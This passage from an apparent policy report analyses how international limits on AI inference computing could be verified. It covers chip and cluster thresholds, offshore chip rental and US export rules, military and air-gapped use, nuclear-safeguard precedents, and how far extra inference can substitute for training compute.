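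Sales rules can also miss people who use a chip without owning it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* notes that a Chinese company could rent time on a processor it could not legally buy. In November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the rule covers overseas data centres that provide "significant computing power" to firms in restricted countries, and it takes effect after 90 days. The word "significant" adds a size threshold for rented computing.

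The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no general exemption for consumer devices. According to its notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the treaty covers any chips that could train or run AI if their combined capacity exceeds the limit. This avoids arguments about how chips are marketed, but the memory amendment leaves unclear which types of memory count. The treaty counts "accelerator memory", whereas MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive type on data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a cheaper type. If the cheaper type also counts, an animation studio with 41 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit with 1,312 GB. Eleven workstations with 128 GB of unified memory each would also exceed it, even if eleven people used them separately.

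If only high-bandwidth memory counts, the studio and the workstations pass the memory test, but so would future consumer machines with far more of the cheaper memory. The 748 GB desktop already has more memory than a server with eight H100s. Such a machine would usually be slower than the server, but one user may not need that speed.

An agreement that exempted all desktops would exempt some machines that can run a trillion-parameter model. Negotiators could limit the exemption to desktops below a certain speed and memory, but that limit would again be a chip or cluster threshold, which they would have to revise as ordinary computers improved.

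### How a fixed threshold erodes

Even if hardware stopped improving, an exempt cluster would become more useful each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. The combined effect of hardware and efficiency gains is best measured by the price of a given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI study (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents.

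A threshold in H100e limits hardware rather than spending, so it does not erode quite that fast. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware. Rahman uses an estimate that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year:

13 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 9.5

If the rest of the fall in price came entirely from using less computing per answer, 16 H100s could answer about 9.5 times as many questions at the same standard after one year. This is an upper estimate, because Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it. They also found that prices fall more slowly as a level of performance ages. After two years the rate is about 4.7-fold a year, and the same division gives a factor of 3.4 instead of 9.5.

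| | Limit at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 9.5-fold a year | 16 H100e | 1.7 H100e | 0.2 H100e |
| At 3.4-fold a year | 16 H100e | 4.7 H100e | 1.4 H100e |

The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep the same amount of work exempt. At the faster rate, it would reach a fraction of one chip within two years, and the agreement would start to cover individual gaming cards. At the slower rate, it would be close to a single H100. Both limits are far below what inspectors could reliably find without a register. However, benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to useful work. Long agentic tasks may get cheaper more slowly than exam questions, in which case the limit would not have to fall as fast.

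### Fixed, falling and capability-indexed thresholds

A fixed threshold is the simplest to write and obey, but over time it exempts more capability and also covers more people. If computing keeps getting cheaper at Rahman's rate, the price of hardware equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $100,000 in five years, and far more small businesses could exceed the limit. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an earlier critique of training rules, argues that regulators have to raise a threshold to spare small companies even as the models below it become more capable.

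Regulators could counter the growth in capability by lowering the threshold on a schedule or whenever the technology requires it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal that covers both training and running AI, would let an international agency reduce its computing limit to compensate for better algorithms. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately in an urgent case. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could block approval, so one that benefited from the higher limit could restore it after 30 days.

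A lower limit would also apply to people who had bought their hardware legally while it was exempt. Inspectors would have no record of those machines, and some owners would not come forward. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring owners to register chips even in clusters well below the size at which monitoring begins. The version on If Anyone Builds It includes a weaker measure, which would have states make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e. It does not require a formal register of these chips, partly because its drafters expect few to be unaccounted for.

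The same notes suggest a different kind of falling threshold to give inspectors time to prepare. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100e would have to declare in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The drawback is that states would have longer to hide chips.

A capability-indexed threshold would depend on what the hardware can do with the models available. For example, an agreement might cover any machine able to run a model that scores above a certain level on tests of dangerous skills. MIRI would ideally set training limits by capability too, but says that nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, when it may be too late. This matters less for inference, because testers can examine a model before anyone decides which machines to cover.

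But a capability index would make the law hard to comply with. A new open-weight model could bring thousands of computers under the agreement on the day of its release, and their owners would have no reason to notice. Scores also depend on how long a model reasons and what software it runs with, so states could dispute each result. And once a model above the threshold fits on a gaming graphics card, inspectors would have to cover those cards too. The index would single out the machines that matter most, but it would give inspectors no new way to find them.

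### Exempt quantities of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards have similar exemptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* lets the government ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities in instrument sensors, material for non-nuclear uses, and plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. The country's safeguards agreement limits the quantities. After the IAEA grants an exemption, the NRC's *Requirements for facilities, locations, and nuclear material outside facilities* still requires facilities to submit reports and bars them from exporting the material until safeguards apply again.

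Other rules exempt small stocks from reporting. The Holy See's agreement requires it to report any site with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium that is not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. It must also add up the material at smaller sites that hold more than one tonne each, and report the total if it exceeds the same limits. An AI agreement could copy this second rule to prevent a state or company from dividing a large stock of chips into exempt clusters.

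The comparison fails in other ways. The American exemptions apply to material that the government has identified in a request, whereas the owner of an exempt cluster would never have to tell anyone about it. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, so a limit in tonnes can last for decades. Small stocks of raw uranium cannot be used as a weapon until someone gathers and processes them, whereas an exempt cluster can run a powerful model by itself.

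## Inference run in countries outside an agreement

An agreement binds only the states that join it, so a data centre in a state that has not joined has no obligations to inspectors. It can still serve customers in every member state.

### Four places in one request

Suppose an engineer in France pastes an 8,000-token program into a coding assistant and gets back a 1,000-token review. A company in Singapore operates the assistant, using an open-weight model and chips it rents in a Malaysian data centre. The company's parent is headquartered in China. A different kind of rule could apply to the request in each of the four countries.

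| Place | Country in the example | Rule that could reach the request |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | France | A ban on buying inference from providers that inspectors cannot check |
| The operator's | Singapore | A licence for AI services, or a duty to identify customers |
| The chips' | Malaysia | A cap on computing within the country, or conditions on the export of the chips |
| The company's legal home | China | A duty on Chinese companies to declare computing they use abroad |

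If France and China were the only members of an agreement that capped computing on each member's territory, neither would count a request that a Chinese company processed in Malaysia. If the agreement instead capped the computing that members' companies use anywhere, the request would count towards China's total. If Malaysia also joined, and some members counted by territory while others counted by ownership, the request could count twice. Negotiators would have to choose one basis for counting or say which takes precedence.

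### Why distance hardly matters

The round trip between France and Malaysia adds perhaps 0.2 seconds to a request, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to write the reply. An agent that made 100 such requests in a row would lose only 20 seconds in a job of about 48 minutes.

The program and the reply total about 36 KB of text, so a million of these requests a day would average only about 3.3 megabits per second. For most written work, an operator can therefore put its chips wherever electricity, prices and laws are favorable.

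### Why traffic at the border is a poor meter

France could try to count the inference it imports by watching its internet links. Encryption hides the text of messages but not their size, their timing or the address at the other end. None of these shows how much computing went into a reply.

Suppose the 1,000-token review came from a model with four billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, writing it took about 8 × 10^12 FLOP. The operator might instead have had Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, make 100 attempts, reason for 20,000 tokens in each, and return only the best review:

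2 × 32 billion × 100 × 21,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about 17,000 times as much computing for the same 4 KB of text. A long wait might be a sign of the extra computing, but busy servers could also cause one, and the attempts could run in parallel without adding much delay. The address doesn't help much either, because it may belong to a gateway that forwards requests to a third country. A state that wanted to count imported inference would need the operator's records.

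### Offshore rental and companies' own restrictions

American law long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

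Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, serves Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal case.

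Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power to Chinese companies, but this figure excludes chips they rent in this way.

AI developers also restrict who can use their models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking China and other unsupported countries from its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI's block depended on the user's location, which a customer can disguise by sending requests through another country. Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the customer, which is harder to change but also harder to check, since a customer can buy through an unrelated reseller.

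### American controls on chips abroad

The broadest American attempt to govern computing in other countries was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and certain model weights, with controls based on destination, volume and end user, according to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that its reasons included the burden on industry and tension with trading partners that the rule had put in a second tier.

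The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced the narrower control on rented computing mentioned earlier. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The control mainly aims to hinder training, but BIS also mentions the running of advanced models.

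Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, the score that BIS also uses for single chips. Divided by the H100's score, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold restricts training much more than inference. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. But the same 758 chips could serve Kimi K2.6 at about 46 billion output tokens a day, based on the rate estimated earlier for sixteen H100s with a large batch. That is roughly 1 per cent of the estimated output of Fireworks, a large host of open models, so about a hundred sites of this size could match it.

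The rule adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A hundred independent sites behind one website would be as hard to classify under this test as under the one in the MIRI treaty. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues.

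The control took effect on 19 November 2026, but data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The control also covers an operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. A separate requirement covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies whose suppliers file reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In the earlier example, new chips for the Malaysian data centre would need a licence regardless of who rented them, and its service to the Chinese-owned operator would need one only above the threshold. The engineer's location would not affect either requirement.

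Despite the new control, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Congress has considered controlling cloud rental. At the start of 2026, BIS did not treat cloud services as exports. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The think tank IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the act among upcoming legislation.

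### Ways to reach foreign inference

A member of an inference agreement could attach conditions to the chips it exports, requiring every buyer to declare its data centres and admit inspectors. The American rules show that a supplier can write such conditions, but they are hard to enforce after delivery because the exporter has no police powers in the buyer's country. It can refuse further sales, but the chips already there keep running. A supplier may also quickly abandon conditions that annoy its allies and cost its companies sales, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

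Members could instead make their own companies responsible for computing they use abroad. American export rules already take a company's legal home into account. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains. For an inference limit, this approach would cover the many foreign data centres of American hyperscalers. But the host country might refuse to admit inspectors, and a company with no parent in a member state would not be covered, so customers who wanted uncounted inference could move to it.

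Customer identification would require clouds to find out who rents their chips and who is behind those customers. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. In June two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But a cloud's direct customer may be a reseller with thousands of customers of its own, and verifying a customer's name doesn't show how many tokens the chips produced. Voluntary reports would also come mainly from the companies least inclined to help with evasion.

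A member state could also ban its residents from buying inference from uninspected foreign providers. It could enforce the ban fairly well against large businesses, which keep invoices and undergo audits. But individuals could pay through an intermediary, and network traffic crossing the border would not show what they had bought. A multinational would not need to buy anything, since its staff could use the company's own servers in a non-party. The ban would also not affect inference used by people in non-parties.

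### How much leverage suppliers have

These measures would work better if non-parties depended on a few suppliers in member states. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips through export controls reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The Biden administration had a similar aim for the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

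The reaction to the November rule is the best recent evidence that suppliers can influence data centres they have no right to inspect. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that, within about a week, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. This was stricter than both the law and Nvidia's own policy of refusing customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Owners put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These are early reactions, and the rule may still change.

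A country's share of the world's computing would fall quickly if it lost its supply of chips. Suppose a non-party has 5 per cent of the stock and gets no more chips while the world total triples every year. Its share would fall to 1.7 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after two. That would reassure rivals who mainly wanted to keep their capacities level. But the country could still run as much inference as before, and more as models became more efficient.

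Owners of closed models have more immediate leverage, because they can cut off a customer in a day. But a country outside the agreement that loses access to Claude can download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission.

Chinese chips currently do less to weaken suppliers' leverage. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells its AI chips predominantly in mainland China, so other countries have few of them as an alternative. Tighter American controls would give those countries more reason to want Chinese chips, and China more reason to export them. China has already threatened countermeasures against the November rule. It has also acquired American chips despite the controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that it has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about 900,000 H100e if each H100e uses as much power as at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

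The strength of the leverage therefore depends mostly on whether China joins. If both China and the United States joined, the agreement would cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the companies that design nearly all AI chips. The other 18 per cent came to roughly 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times what Anthropic used. Some of it is in American companies' foreign data centres, and the rest would depend on the two members for new chips. If China stayed out, it could run its own open models on its own chips and sell both to other countries outside the agreement. Export controls might limit that capacity, but they would not enable inspectors to measure it.

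## Government, military and air-gapped inference

Even if the United States and China both joined an agreement, each would have computers it did not want the other to inspect. Their armed forces and intelligence agencies already use AI models, sometimes on networks with no connection to the internet.

### Where governments run models

When civil servants use commercial chatbots, the inference usually runs in the same data centres that serve everyone else. An inspector could count that inference through the ordinary checks on providers, although the prompts might be confidential. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave about three million staff and contractors access to a government version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work.

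Governments often run secret work in a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs only for government customers with security clearances. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude models for American national-security agencies and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. An inspector might know where these data centres are and roughly how much power they draw, but would need the government's permission to enter them or read their records.

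An air-gapped installation has no physical connection to the internet or other outside networks. Many classified cloud regions are air-gapped, but an agency can also put an air-gapped system in its own basement. Since August 2025, Google has sold a version of its cloud that runs Gemini on a customer's premises without an outside connection. Remote location checks don't work on isolated chips. A device that fingerprinted the building's network traffic would have few cables to monitor, but staff could carry the model's outputs out on paper or a portable drive.

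Some models run on vehicles and weapons. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. It also reported that procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces named DeepSeek's models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a military can run the models without involving the company.

| Setting | What an inspector could learn without special access | What the government would have to reveal |
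|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | The provider's declared chips and total use | Which agency sent a request, and why |
| Classified cloud region | Probably the location and approximate power use | Number of chips, their use and the models |
| Air-gapped installation | Little, if it is small or inside a military base | Its existence, as well as everything above |
| Vehicle or weapon | That the vehicle or weapon exists | Its processor, its software and how it behaves |

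Neither government publishes the number of chips that do this work, and contract values are a poor way to estimate it. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. These amounts are spending limits, and the money can pay for engineers and software as well as computing.

Office use alone might need little hardware. If three million people each received 10,000 tokens of output a day from a model like Kimi K2.6, the total would be 30 billion tokens a day. About 500 H100s could generate that many, based on the earlier estimate for sixteen H100s. Handling busy hours might take three times as many chips. Agents that analyse surveillance data or search for software flaws all day could need far more hardware, and outsiders have no reliable way to estimate how many of these agents there are.

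### How existing rules treat military and security uses

The EU's AI Act leaves out most of these uses. Article 2(3), as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exclusion can therefore cover private contractors as well as defence ministries. Under Recital 24, an explanatory passage reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, an army's use of a system sold for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act, even if the army has not modified the system.

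The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) excludes matters "relating to national defence" from its scope under Article 3(4). Under Article 3(2), a state also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions.

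Both sets of rules depend on what someone uses a system for, which can be hard to establish. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is difficult to separate from public security. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention (2024) keeps regular police work within scope unless national security is at stake. It also keeps "dual use" systems within scope insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

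Excluding some uses by purpose would be especially awkward in an inference limit, because the same rack could serve a bank in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To know which hours counted towards the cap, an inspector would have to learn what the requests were for, which is what the exclusion exists to keep secret.

### Why both exemption and inspection are risky

If an agreement copied these exclusions, every member could legally run uncounted inference on the excluded systems. A state near its cap could move the work of a research institute or a state-owned company onto a defence network. Such a network could also host the most capable closed models, because a classified data centre may be one of the safest places to keep their weights.

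But inspection may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The risk is smaller if inspectors see only what they need, or if the rival's intelligence services already know the rest.

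Even the location of AI chips can be sensitive. An army that depends on AI would not want a possible enemy to know where its data centres are, because the enemy could bomb them. This is a serious objection to a register that lists every chip's address.

Researchers disagree about how much insiders could help with verification. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues assume that such programmes can work in open settings such as academic research, but not in armed forces or secret government projects, where a state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Harack and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for a classified site, at least for planning.

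### Inspecting a site without exposing its secrets

The simplest precaution is to keep AI hardware and advanced weapons in separate buildings. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors learn little of military value from walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a lot from walking past an advanced weapon. They recommend that states start separating the two now, before any agreement exists. Separation would make chips easier to count, but it wouldn't protect prompts and outputs or help with servers that have to be on a ship or at a command post.

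Managed access goes further by letting inspectors in under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The host might cover equipment, restrict the route or keep documents on site. Nuclear safeguards already include some of these protections. Paragraph 8 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) lets a state keep particularly sensitive design information on its premises for inspectors to examine there, instead of sending it to the agency. Paragraph 9 lets a state object to individual inspectors, although the IAEA's board can consider repeated refusals that impede inspections.

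Inspectors could probably use managed access to count the chips in a classified data centre. To learn what the chips had been used for, they would need equipment that both sides trusted, and neither side would readily accept the other's equipment. Harack and colleagues recall that when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistan worried that the technology might let the Americans stop it from using the weapons.

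The sealed room that Cankaya proposes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids the need for shared trust, because each side relies on its own processors. The aim is to deter a state that wants to cheat without getting caught:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

This calculation becomes less reliable if a state can blame every suspicious result on a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on steps for disclosing more information until they can tell an error from a violation. A state would be most likely to refuse the next step at a military site, so an innocent fault there could remain unexplained.

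Harack and colleagues also propose a way to monitor military chips without knowing where they are. Both sides would inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container at a jointly controlled facility, then seal it and install sensors. The owner could then take the container anywhere. It would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that the chips were following the rules. The owner would run the network that carried this evidence, to hide the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

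The researchers call the idea highly speculative and describe several problems. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out a container's position from when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this. Technicians also couldn't replace a broken chip without taking the container back to the facility, though such failures disrupt inference less than training.

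Under one version of the plan, states would do their major AI development in large data centres at known locations and use the hidden containers only for work such as inference. If a state broke the agreement, its development sites would be open to attack but it would keep some of its military inference, so its rival would have less reason to strike first. This assumes that development shifts the balance of power and inference does not. States that believed this would have little reason to limit inference.

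Delaying disclosure could also make inspection more acceptable. A military could give its rival hashes of its records immediately and reveal the records months later, when they were less sensitive. The delay could shrink as trust grew, but until then the rival might learn of a violation too late to respond.

None of this equipment is ready for military use. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. They expect early versions to suit civilian AI better than military AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but militaries are especially reluctant to grant it.

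### Models inside vehicles and weapons

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules for computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about mobile devices, and rate the prospects for verification of AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years.

Their main reason is political. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states are unlikely to let rivals examine one closely enough to check its AI. For example, an inspector might want to confirm that the AI has no electrical connection to the trigger, or that the processor is too weak for full autonomy. Either check could reveal how the weapon works. The owner could also get around a ban on connecting the AI to the trigger by having an AI system elsewhere send the order to fire, although the weapon would then depend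 on a radio link that the enemy might jam.

Rules about the model are harder still to check, because the owner can load different software after the inspector leaves. Hardware that accepted only an approved model might prevent this, but nobody is known to have built it, and armed forces update their software often. A chip could enforce rules during use by shutting down after a violation, but few commanders would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

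The remaining option is to keep logs and examine them after the fighting. Harack and colleagues think that even a review years later might deter some misuse. But if people have to judge whether an attack was lawful, they will also learn about the unit, its equipment and its methods.

Most of these difficulties concern how a weapon behaves. A cap on total computing power could probably ignore weapons, because each one carries so little. A fleet of 100,000 drones, each with a hundredth of an H100's speed, would total 1,000 H100e. The servers that plan the drones' missions might matter more, and those are easier to put in a data centre.

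### A declared military allowance

States could also agree on how much computing to leave uninspected. Harack and colleagues suggest letting each state exempt a small number of sites or AI workloads at first, then tightening the limit over time. The exemptions would reveal to a rival roughly what share of a state's computing was military.

The size of the allowance would be hard to negotiate. If 72 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States and 10 per cent were in China, a 5 per cent allowance would exempt about 720,000 H100e in the United States and 100,000 in China. The American allowance would be more than half of what Anthropic used for all its work at the time. An allowance of 100,000 for each country would look fairer to China, but it would be less than 1 per cent of the American stock, and the Pentagon might want more.

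An allowance also works only if inspectors can count everything outside it. Otherwise a state could declare 100,000 military chips and hide another 100,000, and anyone who discovered the second group might assume it was part of the first. Serial numbers would help inspectors tell the two groups apart.

### Submarine fuel as a precedent

Nuclear safeguards have included a similar arrangement for more than 50 years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on material in peaceful use. The treaty doesn't forbid non-explosive military uses of nuclear material, such as fuelling submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA model agreement sets out how a state can withdraw material from safeguards for these uses.

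The state first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material only peacefully, and that it will not make explosives from it while safeguards are suspended. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances of the suspension as specifically as they can. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, and must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

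An AI agreement could apply the same steps to chips. A state might withdraw 50,000 registered chips for defence, declare their number and type, and present them for inspection when it returned them to civilian use. Its rivals would know how much computing power it had withdrawn, but not how it was using it.

No state has yet completed an arrangement under the nuclear clause, so it is a less tested precedent than its age suggests. Australia, which plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones, was still negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. InDepthNews reports that Brazil is negotiating under a comparable article of a separate agreement.

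The parties also disagree about how the clause should work. The IAEA's director general originally proposed requiring its Board of Governors to approve such withdrawals, according to VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna. The final text requires the agreement of "the Agency" and does not mention the board. Australia and its partners, Britain and the United States, say they will send the finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action" (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna), wording that leaves open whether the board could refuse.

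Critics object to the scale of the exemption. A summary of a panel discussion that the IAEA circulated in 2025 calls the Australian plan an unprecedented transfer of weapons-grade uranium outside safeguards. Rauf (2026) warns in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the system and involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one tonne enriched to 93 per cent would contain enough for about 37. An exemption for a legitimate military need can therefore cover far more material than the amount inspectors are supposed to detect.

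Chips would be harder to check on their return than nuclear material. Inspectors can measure returned material and ask about any that is missing, but a chip comes back in much the same condition whatever it has run. An agreement could therefore count withdrawn chips towards the state's cap as if they had run at full speed the whole time. For 50,000 H100s, this would add about 1.3 × 10^26 operations every 30 days. The state could then keep its military work secret without gaining any room under a cap on total computing, but inspectors would still have to trust it to obey a ban on certain uses.

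## Whether dangerous uses of inference need concentrated computing

The fourth premise of the argument against verifiable inference limits is that someone could do serious harm with uninspected chips, such as those on a military base or in a locked office. If no one could, those chips would not defeat the purpose of a limit. The premise holds much better for harms that need only a good enough model than for those that need a very large number of chips.

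### Capability, computing per task and copies

The danger of running a model depends on three factors. The first is capability, or what the model can do. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

Computing per task is the amount of inference the model uses for one piece of work, including any longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The number of copies is how many tasks the model works on at once. With a fixed stock of chips, an operator has to trade these two off against each other:

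number of copies = total computing power ÷ computing power per copy

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, gives the example of a model that needs 100 times as much inference per task to perform well, so that the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

Sixteen H100s running Kimi K2.6 can hold the caches of about 150 agents with 128,000-token contexts. If each agent had to make 100 attempts at every step, the same chips could support one or two agents.

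A cap on total computing jointly limits the computing used per task and the number of copies running. It affects capability only indirectly, to the extent that extra inference can make up for a weaker model.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord argues that it can make up for a great deal, enough to undermine rules based on training compute. The essay offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

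effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. With 10,000 times the usual inference, it gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute and performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Few operators could run this much inference for every request, but they could do it for a handful of important tasks.

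The main limitation, which Ord acknowledges, is that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point, though Ord expected developers to keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as the small o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles, and its scores were still rising. A revised version, Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, replaces the claim that heavy use of inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds with the more cautious claim that it could "potentially undermine" some of these measures.

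The best test of the argument so far is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The study came out of a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla took benchmark results and the number of tokens each model used from Artificial Analysis, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The results were then grouped by training compute and token use, and the ten best scores in each group were averaged.

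Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training with a tenth of the compute requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference. The two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, so 25 is best read as a rough figure. Both factors fall within Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

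Ord's rule of thumb implies almost the same trade-off between training and inference compute, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4. The main disagreement is over how far an operator can keep substituting inference for training. At this rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 16,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10^27, and the extra tokens would have to keep improving its results. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every half-year period studied. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

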